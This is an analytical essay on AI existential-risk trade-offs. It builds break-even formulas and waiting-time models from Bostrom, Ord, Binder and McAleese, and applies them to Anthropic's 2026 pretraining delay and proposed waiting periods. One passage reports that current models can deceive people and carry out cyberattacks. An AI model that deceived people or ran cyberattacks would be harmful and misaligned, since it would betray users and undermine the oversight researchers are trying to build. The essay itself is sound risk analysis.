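Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early version of the argument. He assumed that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks anyway. But people might be able to change the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. He compared superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build things molecule by molecule and might be used for war or terrorism. Superintelligence could help humanity avoid the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, whereas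 if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it and then face superintelligence as well. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

He still held a version of this view twenty years later. In November 2023 he told UnHerd, a British online magazine, "I would like the AI before some radical biotech revolution." He explained that if AI comes last, humanity has to get through the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI in turn. If AI comes first and goes well, he thinks it will deal with the other two dangers.

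Suppose biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 5% chance of existential catastrophe and AI carries 10%. With AI last, the chance of surviving all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 81%. With AI first, it is 90% if AI then eliminates the other two risks. If the AI risk were 90% instead, the chance would be 9% with AI last and 10% with AI first. AI first is better by the same proportion in both cases because humanity takes the AI risk either way. Bostrom's argument about order therefore has no break-even point, as long as the AI risk is the same early or late. He doesn't claim that it is, and told UnHerd that the matter is more complicated because people need time to prepare for AI.

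This explains how Bostrom could want AI early and still consider it extremely dangerous. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology outline of his 2014 book, gives the book's central thesis as that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an explosion in machine intelligence. He wanted AI early because of the dangers of other transitions, not because of state risks.

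In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. It could deploy countermeasures, or help people settle space so that no single disaster could kill everyone. He admitted that these risks are comparatively small. He expected a superintelligence to reduce many human-made risks too, especially accidents, because it would make fewer mistakes than people and would be better at recognizing when a new technology needs precautions. This reasoning applies less to harm that people cause on purpose.

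Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, wrote a book chapter titled *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. This warning also applies to claims that AI would lower risk. Nobody has seen a superintelligence prevent a catastrophe, so estimates of how much risk it would remove are at least as speculative as estimates of how much it would add.

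### The break-even formula

Most people who now argue that AI is worth its danger compare building it with not building it. That comparison does have a break-even point. It uses three quantities, the last two measured over the same period:

- a is the one-off chance that building AI causes an existential catastrophe.
- S0 is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody builds AI.
- S1 is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe after AI has arrived safely.

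If people build AI, humanity has to survive its arrival and then the rest of the period, which has a chance of (1 − a) × S1. This is better than S0 only if

a < 1 − S0/S1

The right-hand side is the break-even AI risk. In the best case for AI, its safe arrival removes every other danger, so S1 is 1 and the break-even AI risk is 1 − S0, the cumulative background risk.

Ord's estimates for all causes other than AI combine to about 9% over a century. Removing AI's share from his total of one in six, or about 17%, gives roughly 7%. The two results differ because he rounded his figures. The break-even AI risk over one century is therefore between 7% and 9%. Ord puts AI risk at 10%, so on his figures building AI raises total risk even if it removes every other risk. In that case, humanity's chance of getting through the century is 90% with AI, compared with 91% to 93% without it.

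Over two centuries the answer reverses, and building AI now lowers total risk. If the background risk stays at 9% a century, it compounds to 17%, and at 7% a century it compounds to 13.5%. Both are above the AI's one-time risk of 10%. The break-even point is about 112 years at the higher background rate and 145 years at the lower one. The AI is equally dangerous and equally useful in every case, so the answer changes only because the background risk keeps accumulating.

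Neither result is very secure. The AI risk and the risk from everything else differ by only one to three percentage points, while Ord's factor-of-three margin would put the AI risk anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

The table shows the same comparison using the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, which cover extinction by 2100. It gives two estimates of the background risk, one from combining the causes that forecasters estimated separately and one from removing AI from their estimate for all causes.

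| Source | Risk from AI | Break-even, from the separate causes | Break-even, from the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Tournament experts | 3% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

The superforecasters considered AI much less dangerous than Ord does, but they also saw much less for it to prevent. Using their estimate of total risk, the comparison favors building AI, but using their estimates for separate causes, it favors not building it. The results differ because their total is larger than the sum of the separate causes. They may have allowed for dangers they weren't asked about, and medians from separate questions need not add up to the median total. Since the argument depends only on how the risk from AI compares with the risk it would prevent, a person can think that every existential risk is tiny and still oppose building AI on these grounds,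 or think they are all large and favor it.

### Trying the formula on what people have said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once described the alternative to making advanced AI go well as waiting "for the asteroid to hit." He probably meant the asteroid to stand for every other danger. Taken literally, asteroids are one of the weakest reasons to build AI, because Ord estimates the risk from asteroids and comets at one in a million per century. An AI that prevented only impacts would lower total risk only if its own risk were below that.

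S0 and a have to measure the same kind of catastrophe. David Gross's 2% a year is the chance of nuclear war, and 80,000 Hours' figures imply that at most about one nuclear war in 2,000 would be an existential catastrophe. The existential risk from nuclear war is then at most about 0.001% a year, which compounds to 0.1% over a century, so the break-even AI risk is at most about 0.1%. If the 2% were the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, the break-even would be 87%, and almost any AI risk would be worth taking.

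Andrew Ng's 2023 letter *Existential Risk?* gives a different argument that AI is worth building. Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and that he expected it to do enormous good in areas such as healthcare, education and car safety. If a is practically zero, AI passes the test if it reduces the background risk at all, so Ng doesn't need to estimate that risk. His disagreement with Ord is about the size of a. He added that he wanted to talk to people who saw a danger, to make sure he understood their reasons.

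In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander explicitly weighed the risk from AI against the risk of a future without it. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But he expected a future without AI to be "short and grim", with more than a 50% chance that within a hundred years "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela." He thought the most likely cause was synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms. If that didn't kill everyone, he expected economic stagnation, growing authoritarianism and falling birth rates to weaken the world's institutions.

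A 20% AI risk easily passes the break-even test against a 50% background risk, but that 50% includes "careening towards Venezuela", which is not an existential catastrophe. Impoverished and badly governed countries can recover, and S0 should count only the futures from which humanity can't. For Alexander's AI risk to pass, at least 20 of his 50 percentage points would have to be extinction or permanent collapse. He may well believe that this much is, since he called synthetic biology the most likely outcome, but 20% is six times Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. Alexander did not conclude that people should hurry, and he thought short, carefully designed pauses in AI development could greatly improve the odds without adding much risk of social collapse.

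In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a limit on the AI risk he would accept. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. The answers he hoped for included the quantum theory of gravity, which is close to what Gross feared physicists would not live to find.

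Aaronson's 2% is a price for knowledge. It has nothing to do with reducing other risks, so it is not a break-even AI risk in the sense of the formula. But the formula can include it. If someone would give up f of humanity's chance of survival in return for AI's other benefits, the highest AI risk they should accept is

1 − (S0 − f)/S1

Suppose f, the allowance for AI's other benefits, is 2%, and AI removes all other risk. If the background risk over the century is 9%, the limit on AI risk is 11%, and Ord's 10% estimate is now below it. If the background risk is 7%, the limit is 9%, and Ord's estimate is still above it. So when the AI risk and the background risk are this close, even a small allowance can change the result.

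Some readers mistook the Faust parameter for Aaronson's estimate of how dangerous AI is. He corrected them shortly afterward in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but there he also gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity. On those numbers, AI leaves total risk about the same or slightly lower. He also said that even before AI he had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, so he seems to expect AI to remove only part of that risk.

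In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), he narrowed the claim again. The 2% covered only the classic scenario in which a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, destroys humanity. He joked that he got the figure by taking the geometric mean of what his most worried friends would consider sane, about 50%, and what all his other friends would, about 0.1%, which gives 2.2%. He gave a much higher probability to an existential catastrophe that involves AI somehow, because he expected AI to be involved in nearly everything people do.

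If a president launches nuclear missiles on the advice of an AI system, someone using the formula could count the war as AI risk or as background risk. The decision depends on whether the war would have happened without AI. If it would not have, its probability belongs in *a*, or it lowers S1 if the war happens later. Someone who counts only rogue superintelligence will underestimate *a*.

### How far ahead to count

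Under the constant-rate model, S0 approaches zero as the period grows, so the break-even AI risk approaches 100%. If the background risk is 9% a century and AI would remove all of it, someone looking 2,400 years ahead should accept a 90% chance that AI destroys humanity. With no time limit, they should accept any risk below 100%.

The same reasoning applies even if the background risk is small. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests a natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. If that were the only danger, the total risk would still reach 90% over two million years. A peaceful civilization that worried only about asteroids and volcanoes would then have reason to gamble on an AI with a 90% chance of killing everyone.

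The result is different if the background hazard falls over time. Suppose the total hazard over all future time is 0.15. Humanity's chance of surviving forever without AI is then exp(−0.15), or 86%, and the break-even AI risk can never exceed 14%, no matter how much the future is worth. A 20% AI risk, such as Alexander's, would be above the break-even point over every period.

The table gives the break-even AI risk for four projections of the background risk, assuming that AI would remove all of it. The first two start from the same yearly rate. The last row is for someone who considers the first and third projections equally likely and averages their survival probabilities.

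| Background risk without AI | 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 9% a century | 9% | 17% | 61% | 100% |
| Halves about every 110 years (total hazard 0.15) | 7% | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| 9% this century, then none | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Even odds that it stays at 9% or ends after this century | 9% | 13% | 35% | 55% |

Everyone in the table who looks only a century ahead gets an answer between 7% and 9%. Those who look further ahead get anything from 9% to 100%, depending only on what they expect to happen after 2126. So for anyone who cares about the distant future, the case for accepting a large AI risk depends mostly on a forecast of how dangerous the world would be centuries from now without AI. That is much harder to estimate than this century's risk, which is already difficult to estimate.

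The last row shows that uncertainty about the future rate puts an upper limit on the break-even AI risk. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger will pass by itself should believe that humanity has at least a 45% chance of lasting indefinitely without AI, so they should never accept an AI risk above 55%.

How much AI risk someone should accept depends on why they expect the danger to pass. If they expect AI to end it, the later fall in risk belongs in S1, and S0 should describe a world without that help. Others expect better institutions, or defenses against each new weapon, to lower the risk even without AI. The more confident they are in that, the less AI risk they should accept.

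However, the 100% in the first row comes from assuming that the risk never falls without AI, and that with AI it drops to zero and stays there forever. It shouldn't be treated as support for AI. Anyone who thinks nobody can foresee the background risk in the year 4000 should be equally doubtful that AI will still be suppressing it then.

### What AI would have to remove, and for how long

So far the examples have assumed that AI removes all other risk. A version of the formula in terms of total hazard makes it easier to drop that assumption. If H0 is the total hazard over the period without AI, and H1 is the total hazard that remains after AI arrives safely, then

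break-even AI risk = 1 − exp(−(H0 − H1))

Only the difference between the two hazards matters. AI gets credit for the danger it removes, however much danger is left.

At a background risk of 9% a century, the total hazard over two centuries is about 0.19. AI has to remove a hazard of about 0.105, or 56% of that total, to offset a 10% AI risk over the same period. If the background risk is 7% a century, AI has to remove 73% of the total hazard. AI can therefore lower total risk without being a perfect protector, but not if it stops only a third of other catastrophes.

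How likely AI is to reach 56% depends on the sources of the background risk. More than half of Ord's estimate of that risk comes from "other" foreseen technologies and from technologies that nobody has thought of yet. If AI removed all the risk from pandemics, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters but left those two categories alone, the break-even AI risk over a century would be only 3.6%. A break-even of 9% requires assuming that AI will also protect people from unforeseen technologies, some of which AI itself may create.

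The length of the protection matters as much as its strength. If AI removed all background risk for one century and the old rate then returned, the break-even AI risk would be 9% over any longer period, so Ord's 10% estimate would always exceed it. A small but permanent reduction can be worth more. If AI permanently lowered the background risk from 9% a century to 8%, this would justify an AI risk of only 1.1% over the first century. But humanity's future would be an eighth longer on average, which is enough to make up for an AI risk of 11%.

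AI can reduce risk permanently only if the systems stay safe and stay in charge of the relevant defenses through every later upgrade and change of government. If each new generation of AI brings a new chance of disaster, the danger is partly a state risk, and it lowers S1 for as long as people keep building new systems. Bostrom told UnHerd that AI could also let a regime read everyone's communications, work out what each citizen thinks of the leader and make itself immune to overthrow. He counts a bad enough permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. This is a problem for the argument because such a regime would want the same surveillance that could catch every bioterrorist.

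People can reduce most dangers other than AI in ways that don't threaten everyone's lives, such as better vaccines, arms control and settlements away from Earth. S0 should describe a world that uses these measures, so that AI gets credit only for the risk it removes beyond them. If those measures could halve the background hazard, the break-even AI risk over a century would fall from 9% to 4.6%. S0 should also include narrow AI tools, such as a program that spots new viruses in sewage, which may remove some of the pandemic risk without anyone building a superintelligence.

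### The world that never builds AI

The formula compares building AI with never building it. In 2003 Bostrom thought that never building it was hardly an option, because someone would build superintelligence eventually. By 2023 he thought a permanent ban was unlikely, though more likely than a year before, and he worried that fear of AI could lead to one. He told UnHerd that never developing advanced AI would be tragic, and that humanity might go extinct some other way, perhaps through synthetic biology, without ever getting to "roll the die with AI." He still thought people should be slightly more concerned about AI than they were.

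He also doubted that civilization would stay on track through a thousand-year wait. His doubt is consistent with a constant risk of the size Ord estimated. At 9% a century, the chance of going a thousand years without an existential catastrophe is 39%, and at 7% it is 48%. But few people who want to slow AI down propose waiting a thousand years, and the risk of a shorter delay has to be calculated separately.

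Those who think a future without AI would be grim may be overestimating how much the world depends on it, a common mistake about technologies that seem important. In 1978, nuclear power was supposed to be the energy source of the future. Someone told then that American utilities would not start building another nuclear plant for 35 years might have guessed that the cause was a war, an economic collapse or a police state. In fact regulation made new plants too expensive, and the rest of the economy kept growing. A world that restricted AI could get by in the same way, with slow progress in medicine, energy and everything else. It would have real problems, but they would not give it anywhere near a 50% chance of ruin in a hundred years.

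Governments and scientists have also held back human genetic modification and research on deliberately cooling the climate, and only about ten countries have nuclear weapons although many more could build them. These cases are good evidence that a society can give up a promising technology without collapsing, but weaker evidence about existential risk, because most of these restraints have lasted about fifty years or less. A world with a background risk of 9% a century has a 95% chance of getting through fifty years, and even at Alexander's 50% a century the chance is 71%, so survival over that period is roughly what both sides would predict.

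S0 also has to account for the dangers of the ban itself. Some opponents of a long pause argue that computers will keep improving until people can train dangerous systems on a laptop, and that only a worldwide police state could then stop them. A permanent police state could also be an existential catastrophe. Supporters reply that governments could regulate the few companies able to make the most advanced chips, and that progress in AI methods would slow once money and talent had moved elsewhere. This seems plausible for several decades. Over several centuries, a ban would last only if each generation persuaded the next to keep it.

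The defenders' best answer to the muddling-along view is that the background risk will rise. A world without AI would still develop biotechnology, and perhaps nanotechnology and other technologies nobody has imagined. If the background risk were 9% this century, 18% in the next and 36% in the one after, the chance of surviving all three would be 48%, and the break-even AI risk would be 52%. Past decades of muddling along are weak evidence about future risk, because for most of that time nobody could design a virus.

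Whether the risk keeps rising depends partly on whether these dangers are state risks, which last as long as a condition does, or transition risks, which come from a one-time change. According to the EA Forum entry on the distinction, most existential risk seems to come from transitions, because human-made risks tend to be transition risks and are much larger than natural ones. If so, compounding Ord's 9% is the same mistake as compounding a one-time AI risk. Suppose his whole estimate for engineered pandemics and other new technologies comes from a single dangerous period of invention. A second century would then add only the 0.3% from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters. The break-even AI risk over two centuries would be 9.3%, not 17%, and the non-AI risk would take about 450 years to reach 10%. The 17% figure is right only if new dangerous technologies keep arriving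 at about the present rate.

In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei gives an unusual argument for worrying less about AI and more about everything that could go wrong before it arrives. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of any alien civilization, so Amodei reasons that there must be at least one step between the birth of a star and the spread of a civilization across space that almost nothing gets past. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilizations at about our stage. The cause is probably not a superintelligence that takes over and expands, because an expanding AI would be as visible as an expanding civilization.

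The argument works only if the hard step lies in the future, and it could easily be in the past. The origin of life may be so rare that there is nobody else to see. An AI could also destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The lack of visible civilizations also gives some reason to doubt that AI saves them, since any it had saved should be visible, unless nearly all civilizations died before they could build it or the survivors chose to stay home.

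A more serious problem for the defenders is that AI is likely to speed up the technologies they fear. The section "A century in a decade" in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists discoveries and inventions from 1925 to 2025, including penicillin, biological weapons and the atomic bomb. If AI fits another such century into ten years, the next equivalents of those weapons will come sooner than they would have without AI. Faster progress can still reduce the total danger if the new defenses arrive before the new weapons. But Bostrom wanted AI to come before a biotechnology revolution, and an AI that could make that revolution safe could probably also start it.

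## Building advanced AI now or later

Few people who want to hold AI back propose never building it, so the practical choice is usually when to build it. Each year without superintelligence prolongs exposure to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes it might prevent, but may also give researchers time to learn how to make AI safer. The break-even formula leaves out this possible safety gain because it compares building AI with never building it, so an AI that passes the break-even test today can still be worth delaying.

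Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and an AI built now would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of background risk. If research during that time would cut the risk from AI to 5%, waiting lowers total risk by about four points. If it would cut the risk only to 9.5%, waiting raises total risk slightly.

### Binder's model

Damon Binder built a simple model of this trade-off in 2021. In it, people choose when to build a superintelligence, solely to maximize the chance that humanity ends up safe. If the AI is aligned, humanity is safe for good, and if it isn't, humanity goes extinct. All good outcomes count equally, so reaching one ten years sooner has no value in itself.

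Let h be the background risk per year, and let a(t) be the chance that an AI built t years from now causes extinction. Humanity has to survive until year t and then survive the AI, so the chance of ending up safe is

P(t) = exp(−ht) × (1 − a(t))

The first factor shrinks with every year of waiting, and the second grows if AI is getting safer. The slope of P(t) shows which effect is larger:

P′(t) = exp(−ht) × [−a′(t) − h(1 − a(t))]

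Here a′(t) is the yearly change in AI risk, which is negative when AI is getting safer. Waiting improves the odds as long as the bracket is positive, which means

yearly fall in AI risk > h × (1 − a)

The right-hand side is slightly less than h because a background catastrophe causes no additional loss in futures where the AI would have killed everyone anyway.

Binder then assumes that AI risk falls at a constant proportional rate d, so that a(t) = a₀ exp(−dt), where a₀ is the risk today. The yearly fall is then d × a. It is large at first and shrinks as the AI gets safer, until it only just covers the background risk:

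d × a = h × (1 − a), which gives a = h/(h + d)

Waiting is better while AI risk is above this threshold, and people should build once the risk has fallen to it. The wait is ln(a₀/threshold)/d years, or zero if the risk is already below the threshold.

In this example, AI risk is 10% today and falls at 10% a year. If h is 0.1%, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and AI risk takes about 23 years to reach it. Waiting that long gives an overall chance of survival of about 97%, compared with 90% for building immediately. If h is 1%, the threshold is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%, and the wait is about one year. The table shows the effect of building earlier or later than that.

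| Years of waiting | AI risk by then | Survival, background risk 0.1% a year | Survival, background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 93.5% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 95.4% | 87.2% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 100 | practically zero | 90.5% | 36.8% |

At the lower background risk, the exact date hardly matters. A ten-year wait gets most of the benefit, and any wait of up to about 105 years is better than building now. At the higher background risk, the ideal wait improves the odds by only 0.05 percentage points, so there is no real reason to wait, and a ten-year delay lowers them by nearly three points.

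The lower rate is roughly what Ord's estimates for non-AI risks imply if the risk is spread evenly over the century. A rate of 1% a year means a 63% chance of existential catastrophe this century without AI, which is more than even Scott Alexander's grim forecast requires. Someone who mistakenly used David Gross's 2% for nuclear war as h would get a threshold of 17% and conclude that an AI with a 10% risk should go ahead today.

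Binder notes that the rule for waiting compares only neighboring moments. If AI risk were going to stay at 10% for ten years and then drop to 2% after a breakthrough, each of those ten years of waiting would look wasted by that rule, even though waiting for the breakthrough would raise survival from 90% to 97%.

### Why the model always ends in building

Binder also found that if the background rate never falls below some minimum, building is right eventually, however dangerous the AI is. Call the minimum m. After t years of waiting, the chance of survival is at most exp(−mt), even if the AI has become perfectly safe. Building today gives a chance of 1 − a₀. The best date therefore can't be later than

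t = ln(1/(1 − a₀))/m

With a minimum of 0.1% a year, that is 105 years for an AI with a 10% risk today and about 2,300 years for one with a 90% risk. If research could never reduce the 90% risk, the best time to build that AI would be now, because waiting would only add background risk.

This conclusion comes from assuming a constant rate, or at least one that never approaches zero, because humanity is then certain to die out without AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that catastrophe would also be inevitable if technology stopped advancing at a level that still carried some danger.

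A society that delays AI can still reduce other risks by improving vaccines and negotiating arms control. If the background rate started at 0.1% a year and these efforts cut it by 2% of its current value each year, the total hazard over all future time would be 0.05, and humanity would have a 95% chance of lasting indefinitely without AI. Building an AI whose risk stayed at 5% or more would then never improve humanity's chance of survival. For the AI in the table, which keeps getting safer, the best delay would increase from 23 years to 29.

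The minimum annual risk also has to be large for the result to matter in practice. If the only risk were natural extinction, at 1 in 870,000 a year, the deadline for building an AI that carries a 10% risk would be about 92,000 years away.

### Builders who put their own survival first

Binder's h is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, but he points out that most of those who might build a superintelligence care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants. A nuclear war, for example, could destroy a government without ending the species. If that government estimates its own risk of destruction at 1% a year, it will build a superintelligence once AI risk falls to 9%, while the rest of humanity would be better off waiting until AI risk falls to 1%. With the figures above, humanity's chance of survival would then be about 91% instead of 97%. Models that count each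 person's ordinary death raise h much further.

Binder concludes from this that publishing a safety technique might increase existential risk. The technique could make AI safe enough for a self-interested builder to go ahead, but not safe enough for building it to be good for everyone.

The claim that publishing a safety technique can do harm seems to need an extra assumption. Suppose AI risk is 12% and a government will build once it falls to 9%. Without the technique, the government waits nearly three years and builds at 9%. If the technique cuts the risk to 8%, the government builds at once, and humanity faces a slightly lower risk than if the government had waited. Publishing does harm only if the wait would have changed something else, such as giving other countries time to negotiate a treaty, or if the technique works less well than the government thinks.

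### What McAleese expects from a year's delay

In 2022, McAleese tried to quantify both sides of the trade-off. He guessed that a superintelligence created that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a figure between Ord's 10%, which allows for a century of safety work, and the 90% or more he thought possible with no safety work. He guessed that each further year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so researchers would solve the problem in about fifty years.

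Several other risks rise with delay. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese added up the state risks, mainly nuclear war and environmental damage, and got about 0.003% a year. That is some 300 times smaller than the gain from a year of research. If those were the only other dangers, he wrote, humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without building up much risk. (It would come to about 3%.)

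McAleese considered the risks from other new technologies much more important. Ord's estimates of the risks from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, foreseen and unforeseen, combine to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if these other risks were growing or were larger than the risk from AI, and that delaying AI would reduce total risk if they were small or shrinking.

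His own numbers favor delay more clearly than that. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, it adds less than 0.1% a year, still far below the one percentage point he expects from research. The comparison depends more on how much of the risk falls in the years of waiting than on the century's total. If the whole 8% fell within the next decade, the risk would be almost 0.9% a year, and the risk of waiting and the benefit of research would be much closer.

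The assumption that AI risk falls by one point a year is the weakest part of the analysis. McAleese expected diminishing returns, but thought a growing field and more relevant experiments would roughly offset them and keep the decline linear. Going from 50% to 49% is probably a lot easier than going from 2% to 1%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a linear decline, the best wait is the full fifty years, and the chance of survival is 95%. If AI risk instead falls by 2% of its current level each year, which is also one point in the first year, the best wait is about 118 years and the chance of survival is 85%.

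McAleese also discussed ways to make a delay of the same length safer. One is what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If synthetic biology were delayed too, people would face less danger from it while they waited for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who generally favor faster progress, agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more than speeding or slowing all research. Differential development would require a lot of international cooperation, and McAleese warned that a war between great powers could make that much harder.

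### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Binder's model assumes that AI gets safer over time. The next table keeps the background risk at 0.1% a year and the starting AI risk at 10%, and changes only how fast AI risk falls.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | AI risk at which to build | Best wait | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 0 years | 90.0% |
| 1% of itself | 9.1% | 10 years | 90.0% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 37 years | 91.8% |
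| 10% | 1.0% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 35% | 0.3% | 10 years | 98.7% |

Below about 0.9% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile at all. In the first row, AI poses a one-time risk that is the same whenever people build it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it. He rejects the common picture of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His view is surely right as a description of how engineering works, and it gives reason to expect that AI risk can fall. It doesn't establish how fast the risk falls, or that it falls with time rather than with effort.

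Waiting may also be worth more at some times than at others. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI. It would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria." Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how those failures arise and how to prevent them. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

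If "greatly" means that two years would halve the risk, the rate is about 35% a year. In Binder's model, someone who believes that has a reason to wait about ten years, because every further two years would halve the remaining risk. Waiting another year would lower AI risk by more than a background risk of 0.1% until AI risk is down to about 0.3%. Amodei opposes a pause for reasons the model leaves out. He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he values what AI could do for medicine and poverty in the meantime.

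Extra time helps only if people use it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that companies need to spend the time on "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing."

Delay can also increase AI risk. Computer chips keep improving while people hold off building a superintelligence, and McAleese worried that this hardware overhang would eventually let many more groups build one, including small teams without safety staff. In the first example, waiting ten years lowers AI risk from 10% to 3.7%. If a rush to build at the end of the wait raised it to 9.1%, the delay would not have lowered total risk.

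The same can happen with algorithms. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies test each new version of a model for a minimum period before using it internally, while training continues. Blocking training during that period would let better methods pile up unused. It would also give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, so a badly designed rule could reduce safety testing and still cause delay.

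### Waiting while others build

Binder's model has a single decision-maker, but several companies and at least two countries are working on advanced AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down together. One of them warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

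Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stopped. Tan's *The Suicide Region* finds the same pattern between countries. Standard investment theory predicts that people will put off a risky, irreversible step when they are very uncertain about it. A race to be first can reverse that, and Tan uses this to explain why the United States and China are speeding up despite acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

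For one company acting alone, the chance that a less careful rival builds superintelligence first may matter far more than pandemics or war. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley illustrates this with an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly and 60% if someone else does. Suppose waiting a year would give a rival an even chance of finishing first. Even if Anthropic's own AI became perfectly safe during that year, the overall chance of things going well would be half of 60% plus half of 100%, or 80%, so waiting alone would at best leave the odds unchanged.

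Those percentages are invented, and people at every company may believe the others are the careless ones. If all the companies slow together, no rival gets ahead and the problem mostly goes away. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic set two conditions for a pause to hold. The leading companies would have to take part, and there would have to be a credible way to show they had slowed.

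### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The delay will last at least six weeks and is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects including alignment.

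If the delay put off a protective superintelligence by the full six weeks, a background risk of 0.1% a year would add about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of an existential catastrophe. The delay would offset this if it lowered AI risk from 10% to about 9.99%. If AI risk fell at Binder's illustrative rate of 10% a year, six weeks would lower it by about 0.12 percentage points, more than ten times what is necessary.

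Better security alone might justify a six-week delay. If six weeks of work made theft of the model one percentage point less likely, and a theft would add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, the work would lower that risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is about as much as the delay would add.

The real delay is probably much shorter than six weeks, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. At 0.1% a year, a delay of that length adds about 0.0007% of background risk, or roughly 1 in 150,000. The benefit doesn't shrink in the same way, because it depends on the work people do during the six weeks and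 on whether the transferred staff stay in their new jobs.

It could also be close to zero. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement.

The added risk from competition could easily be larger than the background risk. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By RogerDearnaley's percentages, a delay that made someone else one percentage point more likely to finish first would add 0.2 percentage points of risk, about twenty times the background risk of a full six weeks. But if the delay encouraged other companies to slow down, the benefit could be many times what Anthropic would achieve by slowing down alone.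 Both effects are hard to estimate, and either could determine whether the delay was worthwhile.

### Longer delays

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model to help develop later ones, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate the figure in their title, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure, which would cap the share of computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable at 15%.

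| Measure | Estimated delay | Background risk added, at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.0007% |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 0.01% |
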